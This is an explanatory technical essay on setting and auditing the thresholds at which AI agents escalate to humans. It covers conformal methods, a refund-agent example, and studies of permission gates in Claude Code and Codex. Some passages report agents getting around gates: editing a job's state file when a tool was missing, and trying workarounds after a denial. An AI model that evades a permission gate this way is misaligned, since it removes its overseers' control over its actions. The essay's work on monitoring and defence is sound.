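The most common method is split conformal prediction. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for help. One of their robots works in an office kitchen. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works in five steps:

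1. The researchers collect 400 sample scenarios and label the right next action in each, which takes them about an hour and a half.
2. For each scenario, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, that the right action is not on the list. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The researchers calculate a score for each scenario, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
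4. They sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest. For an error target of 15%, the cut-off is the score at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. Suppose that score is 0.80.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20. If exactly one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.70 and the metal bowl 0.25, both options remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

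If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the ranking. It therefore falls within the first 341 at least 85% of the time, and whenever it does, the options the robot kept include the right one. This guarantee requires only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A sample from March and a new case from December are not exchangeable if customers ask for different things before Christmas.

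KnowNo can meet its target even when the language model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, KnowNo still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the resulting sets of options are then useless.

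The 85% is an average over all the samples of 400 cases that the researchers might have drawn. With any one sample, the true rate could easily be between 81% and 88%. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure of reaching 85%, so they calibrated for a stricter target, which with 400 cases is an error rate of about 11%.

In the kitchen, KnowNo's plans were right in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when the robot never asked for help. A simpler method that relied on the model's own probabilities could match the 87%, but it asked in 81% of trials, compared with 67% for KnowNo. With KnowNo, the robot completed 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee covers only the plan. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each sample task by its worst step, so the guarantee applies to the whole task. In a sorting task with a 25% error target, the robot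 asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

The guarantee has two limits that matter for other agents. First, it assumes that people answer correctly. If they chose the wrong option in one in ten of the kitchen robot's requests, its failure rate would rise from 13% to up to 20%. Second, the 15% target applies to all tasks together, including those where the robot asks for help. A robot that asks in 67% of tasks could make all of its permitted errors in the other 33%, and would then be wrong in nearly half of the tasks it handles alone.

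### Limiting missed escalations

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, can limit missed escalations directly. It works for any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. The share of requests on which the agent acts alone and is wrong is such a loss, because raising the threshold never adds to it. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the share of missed escalations in the sample is at most

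target − (1 − target) / number of cases

With a target of 5% and 400 cases, the limit is 0.0476, so the sample may contain at most 19 missed escalations. The refund agent would miss about 14 in 400 at a threshold of 0.90 and about 26 if it never asked. The method would therefore usually choose a threshold that escalates the hardest group. But the shop needs to know the right answer to all 400 requests, including those the agent would have decided alone, and checking them costs $1,200.

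An operator may prefer to limit the error rate only among requests the agent decides alone. Raising the threshold can increase this rate. Suppose the agent states a confidence of 0.92 on clothing requests, where it is right 99% of the time, and 0.97 on electronics requests, where it is right 92% of the time. A threshold of 0.95 would send the clothing requests to a reviewer and leave the agent with electronics, where it is wrong 8% of the time.

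Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a method called Learn then Test for such cases. It assumes that the error rate at each possible threshold is too high, and approves a threshold only if the sample makes this very unlikely. It applies a stricter standard when there are more thresholds to test, since one of many could pass by luck. The operator can then be, for example, 95% sure that every approved threshold meets the limit.

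This assurance takes a lot of data. If the refund agent decides 360 of 400 requests alone and gets 14 of those wrong, its error rate is about 4%. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well about one time in five, so the threshold would not pass the method's test for a 5% limit. To tell 4% from 5%, the shop would need about 1,300 checked requests that the agent decided alone.

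### Why an average can hide a failing group

Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a system that is always right for group A, which makes up 90% of people, and never right for group B, the other 10%. The system meets a 90% target exactly. Similarly, if the refund shop allows missed escalations on 5% of 1,000 requests, all 50 could come from 100 customers who write in Portuguese, and half of those customers would get the wrong decision.

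No method can guarantee the target rate for every individual case without further assumptions, but an operator can get the guarantee for groups named in advance by running the calculation separately on each one. This leaves less data for each group. If KnowNo's 400 scenarios were divided equally among ten groups, each group would have 40, and the true success rate in a group could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 94%. For a 5% error target, if a group has fewer than 19 cases, the method keeps every option and the agent always asks.

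### Six changes that can make a threshold wrong

| Change | What breaks | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of cases | Nobody has measured the agent's accuracy on them | Counts by type, and a check for unusual inputs |
| A changed link between confidence and accuracy | The threshold no longer marks the intended accuracy | Checked answers, especially near the threshold |
| A new model version or prompt | Confidence scores and the agent's own habit of asking | The same recorded cases, run through both versions |
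| Different people answering | The benefit of asking, and the labels | Planted cases and second opinions |
| Changed costs | The cost ratio, even if the scores are still calibrated | A regular review of the costs |
| The threshold itself | The past data no longer describe the cases or people's behaviour | A random share of cases kept at the old threshold |

If the mix of familiar requests changes, the shop's cost-based threshold is still right. Suppose that before Christmas 300 requests in 1,000 are hard instead of 100, and only 400 are easy. The agent should still escalate the hard ones, but the reviewer now has three times as much work. A new kind of request is a bigger problem. If the shop starts selling gift cards, it can't tell how reliable a stated confidence of 0.95 is, because it has no past cases showing how often the agent is right about gift cards.

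A change in the link between the agent's confidence and its accuracy is the hardest to notice. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the agent's documents still give the old rule. Its accuracy on the 600 easiest requests falls from 98% to 85%, and the cost of its errors on them rises from $360 to $2,700. Charts of the requests and of the agent's confidence wouldn't show a problem, because both look the same as before.

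A threshold set for one model may not hold for its replacement, since even closely related models begin to escalate at very different levels of accuracy. The operator knows when the model changes, unless the provider updates it without notice.

New reviewers change both where the threshold should be and the data used to check it. Suppose temporary reviewers are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent of the agent's. On requests where the agent is right 92% of the time, they would agree with it only about 79% of the time. The shop would conclude that the agent had become worse and raise the threshold, but the threshold should be lower because asking these reviewers helps less.

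Accuracy data doesn't show when costs have changed. If a payment company starts charging the shop $15 for every disputed refund, a wrong decision costs $45 and the threshold rises to 0.933. The 300 requests at 0.92 should now go to a reviewer, and leaving them with the agent wastes $180 per 1,000 requests. If the agent's prompt also lists the costs, updating them there can change its confidence scores, as Kudum and colleagues found with code reviewers.

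The threshold can also change the conditions that made it right. If customers discover that the agent pays without review when they describe a parcel as damaged, more of them may do so. Users who get too many requests find ways to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to allow some shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. The requests that still reach these users therefore differ from the ones on which their answers were measured.

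An agent may also react to a refusal by trying another route. According to OpenAI's documentation for Auto-review, Codex receives an instruction after each denial not to seek the same result through a workaround. An operator who makes a gate stricter should therefore check what the agent does after a denial, as well as how many actions the gate stops.

### Remedies and the labels they need

When only the mix of cases has changed, the operator can reweight the old sample. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) showed how to do this for conformal prediction. Each old case gets a weight equal to its kind's current share of cases divided by its previous share. For the shop's Christmas mix, hard requests get a weight of 3, easy ones two thirds, and those in between 1.

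Reweighting makes the sample less informative, because a few cases count for a lot. With the Christmas weights, 400 old cases are about as informative as 273 new ones. If only four of the 400 involved gift cards, which now make up 30% of requests, the sample is only about as informative as 42 new cases. If none did, reweighting can't help. The method also assumes that the agent is as accurate on each kind of request as before, and that the operator knows the new mix. Angelopoulos and Bates call this a somewhat restricted case.

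The same counting argument gives a simple alarm for requests unlike anything in the sample. The shop scores how unusual each past request is, perhaps by its distance from the most similar other requests, and escalates any new request that scores above 99% of them. If nothing has changed, this flags about 1% of ordinary requests, which costs about $30 per 1,000 requests. The shop can start using the alarm at once because it doesn't need to know the right answers. However, the alarm detects only unfamiliar requests, so it would miss the shortened refund period.

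When conditions drift slowly, the operator can give recent cases more weight, or use only the latest few hundred. Either method leaves less data for setting the threshold. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the sample is never worth more than about 199 equally weighted cases, however long the record. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound on the loss of accuracy, but it depends on how far conditions have moved, which nobody knows exactly. In their example, a program that forecasts temperatures recovered quickly from a sudden change by using a window of recent cases, which was possible because the true temperature is known soon after each forecast.

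Gibbs and Candès (2021) went further with adaptive conformal inference, which assumes nothing about how conditions change. The system starts with an error target, such as 5%, and adjusts the level it actually uses after each case:

new level = old level + step × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the system was wrong on the last case and 0 otherwise. With a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which makes the system more cautious, and any other case raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one case in 20 is a miss. Over 10,000 cases, the average error rate must be within about one percentage point of the target, however the cases change. Because this is an average over time, a week with far too many misses and several overcautious weeks can still average out to 5%.

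The rule requires feedback after every case on whether the system was wrong, but the refund shop notices only about a quarter of the agent's unreviewed errors. If the agent never asked for help, it would be wrong on 6.6% of requests, but the shop would record errors on fewer than 2%. Because the recorded rate would be below the 5% target, the rule would keep relaxing the threshold until the agent stopped asking altogether.

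Random audits can supply the missing labels, but they make the threshold slower to adapt. If the shop audits one in ten unreviewed requests, it can count each miss it finds ten times. It must then adjust the threshold in steps about a tenth as large to keep it from jumping around, so the threshold takes about ten times as many requests to respond to a change.

Newer methods for language-model systems have the same difficulty. The online method of Dang and colleagues needs feedback on every answer the system gives, and Saketos and colleagues' method stops collecting labels at each confidence level that passes its test. Better formulas won't remove this limit, because an agent's log doesn't contain the information they need. A team with a fixed budget would gain more from audits than from a more advanced way of updating the threshold.

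### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

An independent test of Claude Code's auto mode shows how much an error rate can depend on the cases tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests, written for the test, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the scope of the action or the level of risk was not. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged whether the user had authorised each one.

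In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on real cases. Ji and colleagues say the two figures don't contradict each other, because they made the requests in their test deliberately ambiguous. But an operator who had read only the 17% figure would have expected auto mode to stop far more of these actions than it did.

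Part of the gap comes from edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check by the gate. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions, and no change to the gate's threshold could have stopped them. When the command-line tool for a job was missing, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the job's state. On one task, cleaning up the files left over from building software, the miss rate was 92.9%.

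Of the 160 actions the gate examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. With both error rates this high, a stricter threshold would mostly reduce missed unauthorised actions at the expense of blocking more authorised ones. The gate needed better information about what the user had authorised.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports a miss rate of 94.4% when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered everything linked to a work ticket. The gate seems to have reacted more to the size of an action than to whether the user had authorised it. It also blocked 34.8% of authorised actions in high-risk settings, compared with 9.2% in low-risk ones. Claude Opus made the initial judgements about which actions the user had authorised, and people checked them, so the labels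 may still contain some errors.

Few operators will see only ambiguous requests. If one in ten unauthorised actions came from an ambiguous request and the rest resembled Anthropic's real cases, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If half came from ambiguous requests, it would be 49%. An operator therefore needs to know how often its own users make ambiguous requests, which can't be learned from either study.

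Test results can go out of date too. Ji and colleagues published theirs in April 2026. By August, Anthropic had given the gate more context, including whether a project contains unsaved work that the agent's next command could discard, so the current rates could be quite different.

### A reviewer update that OpenAI withdrew

*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog post about OpenAI's Codex, describes an update to the prompt for Auto-review, the agent that checks Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI released the update on July 9, 2026. According to the post, Auto-review then began to mistake ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for attempts to steal data, and the publishing of software packages for attacks.

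OpenAI restored the earlier version on July 13. The release note quoted in the post mentions only "a prompting regression", so the post is the only source for the details of the false alarms. It gives no rate for them, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many users the problem affected.

A test on recorded actions might have caught such a fault before release. In Trębacz and colleagues' test, the reviewer denied only about nine in 1,000 requests that employees had approved. If a new prompt raised that to 30 in 1,000, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance. To catch this fault, the recorded requests would have to include enough uploads to private repositories, which are common in software work.

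Users notice at once when an update stops too many actions, because it interrupts their work. An update that let more dangerous actions through would have interrupted nobody and could have stayed in place for months. OpenAI's quick reversal is therefore not evidence that the company would catch the opposite mistake as quickly.

### How many cases a check needs

If an operator checks a number of cases and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of cases checked, at 95% confidence. With no misses in 300 audited cases, the rate could be as high as about 1%. For the refund shop, which handles 1,000 requests at a time, that could mean nearly ten unnoticed errors.

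The uncertainty is greater when misses do occur. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 dangerous actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9–30%. An operator who planned for 17% could face almost twice as many misses. With ten times as many cases and the same miss rate, the interval would narrow to 14–21%.

Dividing the cases into groups widens the intervals again. If the 300 audited cases cover ten types of product equally, each type has 30, and finding no misses in 30 is still consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, at least one group will look bad by chance 64% of the time. The shop should take a second sample from a suspicious group before it changes that group's threshold.

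These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Fifty actions from one coding session may all depend on a single misunderstanding, so the operator learns much less from them than from fifty actions from different sessions.

The operator also needs to know how quickly audits would reveal a change. Suppose the refund agent's accuracy on the 300 middle requests falls from 92% to 80%, while its stated confidence stays at 0.92. This raises the error rate on the 900 requests it decides alone from 4% to 8%. The shop audits 90 of the 900 and sounds an alarm if it finds eight or more errors. About 3% of normal batches would set off the alarm by chance, compared with 43% of batches after the change. On average, the shop would find out after a little more than two batches, or about 2,300 requests. Until then, each batch costs the shop an extra $1,080 in errors.

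### A test procedure for the refund agent

Before the agent decides anything, the shop should run it silently. Reviewers decide 1,000 requests as usual, without seeing the agent's answers, while the software records what the agent would have done and how confident it was. If people already handle every request, the trial adds little cost beyond the computing. It provides correct answers to compare with the agent's at every level of confidence, including for the 600 easy requests, a kind that reviewers will no longer see once the agent handles them. The shop can then measure the agent's accuracy on the middle group with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

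A silent trial works less well for an agent whose actions change what happens next. If the trial records a command to delete a branch without running it, the record shows the agent's first step but not what it would have done afterward. A copy of the system with no real data in it works better for testing such agents.

Audits can easily miss rare but serious errors, so the shop also needs to plant test cases. If one request in 1,000 is an organised fraud, a batch of 90 audits has less than a 9% chance of including one. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The shop could write 300 fraudulent requests and run them through the agent in a test environment. If the agent handled all of them correctly, its miss rate on fraud of that kind would probably be below 1%. Real fraudsters may try something else, so the shop should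 add new examples whenever it discovers a fraud. Planted cases should include vague requests as well as plainly dangerous ones, since auto mode did far worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests.

Random audits continue for as long as the agent is working. The shop should choose which groups to examine before it looks at the results, for example by product, language and refund size. Otherwise it can always find some group that looks bad. Reviewers need checks too, because their attention can fade during a long session, as it seemed to in Anthropic's study. Auto mode's block rate in that study stayed the same regardless of session length.

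Every change of model or prompt requires a new test on recorded cases. The shop can run 2,000 old requests through both versions and send a reviewer only those on which the versions differ. If they differ on 5%, reviewing those 100 requests costs $300. Some differences will be noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, the shop should also run the old version twice and count how often its answers differ. Comparing case by case matters because a new version that is better overall can still fail on cases that the old one handled.

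The shop should keep some of the recorded cases away from the people who adjust the prompt. When Apollo Research retested auto mode after Anthropic's improvements, it used some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the gate's better results on those attacks could not have come from tuning it to the test.

The shop needs to choose a fallback threshold before an emergency. After a bad update, the best fallback may be the previous version, as it was for OpenAI. When no update is to blame, the shop can raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. Per 1,000 requests, this costs $180 if the alarm is false and saves $900 if the agent's accuracy on the middle group really has fallen to 80%. Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in six. With the audit rule above, this holds if such drops begin in more than about one batch in 80.

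Raising the threshold to 0.95 means 400 reviews instead of 100, so the shop needs enough staff to handle them. If it doesn't have them, the agent should hold the extra requests until a reviewer is free. A threshold of 0.95 is still too low if the agent has become wrong about requests on which it states 0.98 confidence, as with the shortened refund period. The agent should then escalate all requests of that kind until someone has corrected its documents.

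The stricter threshold also provides the labels the shop needs to decide whether it can end the emergency and return to 0.90, because reviewers now see all 300 of the middle requests in each batch. They would find about 24 errors in the agent's provisional answers if its accuracy were still 92%, and about 60 if it had fallen to 80%, so the shop can decide after a single batch.
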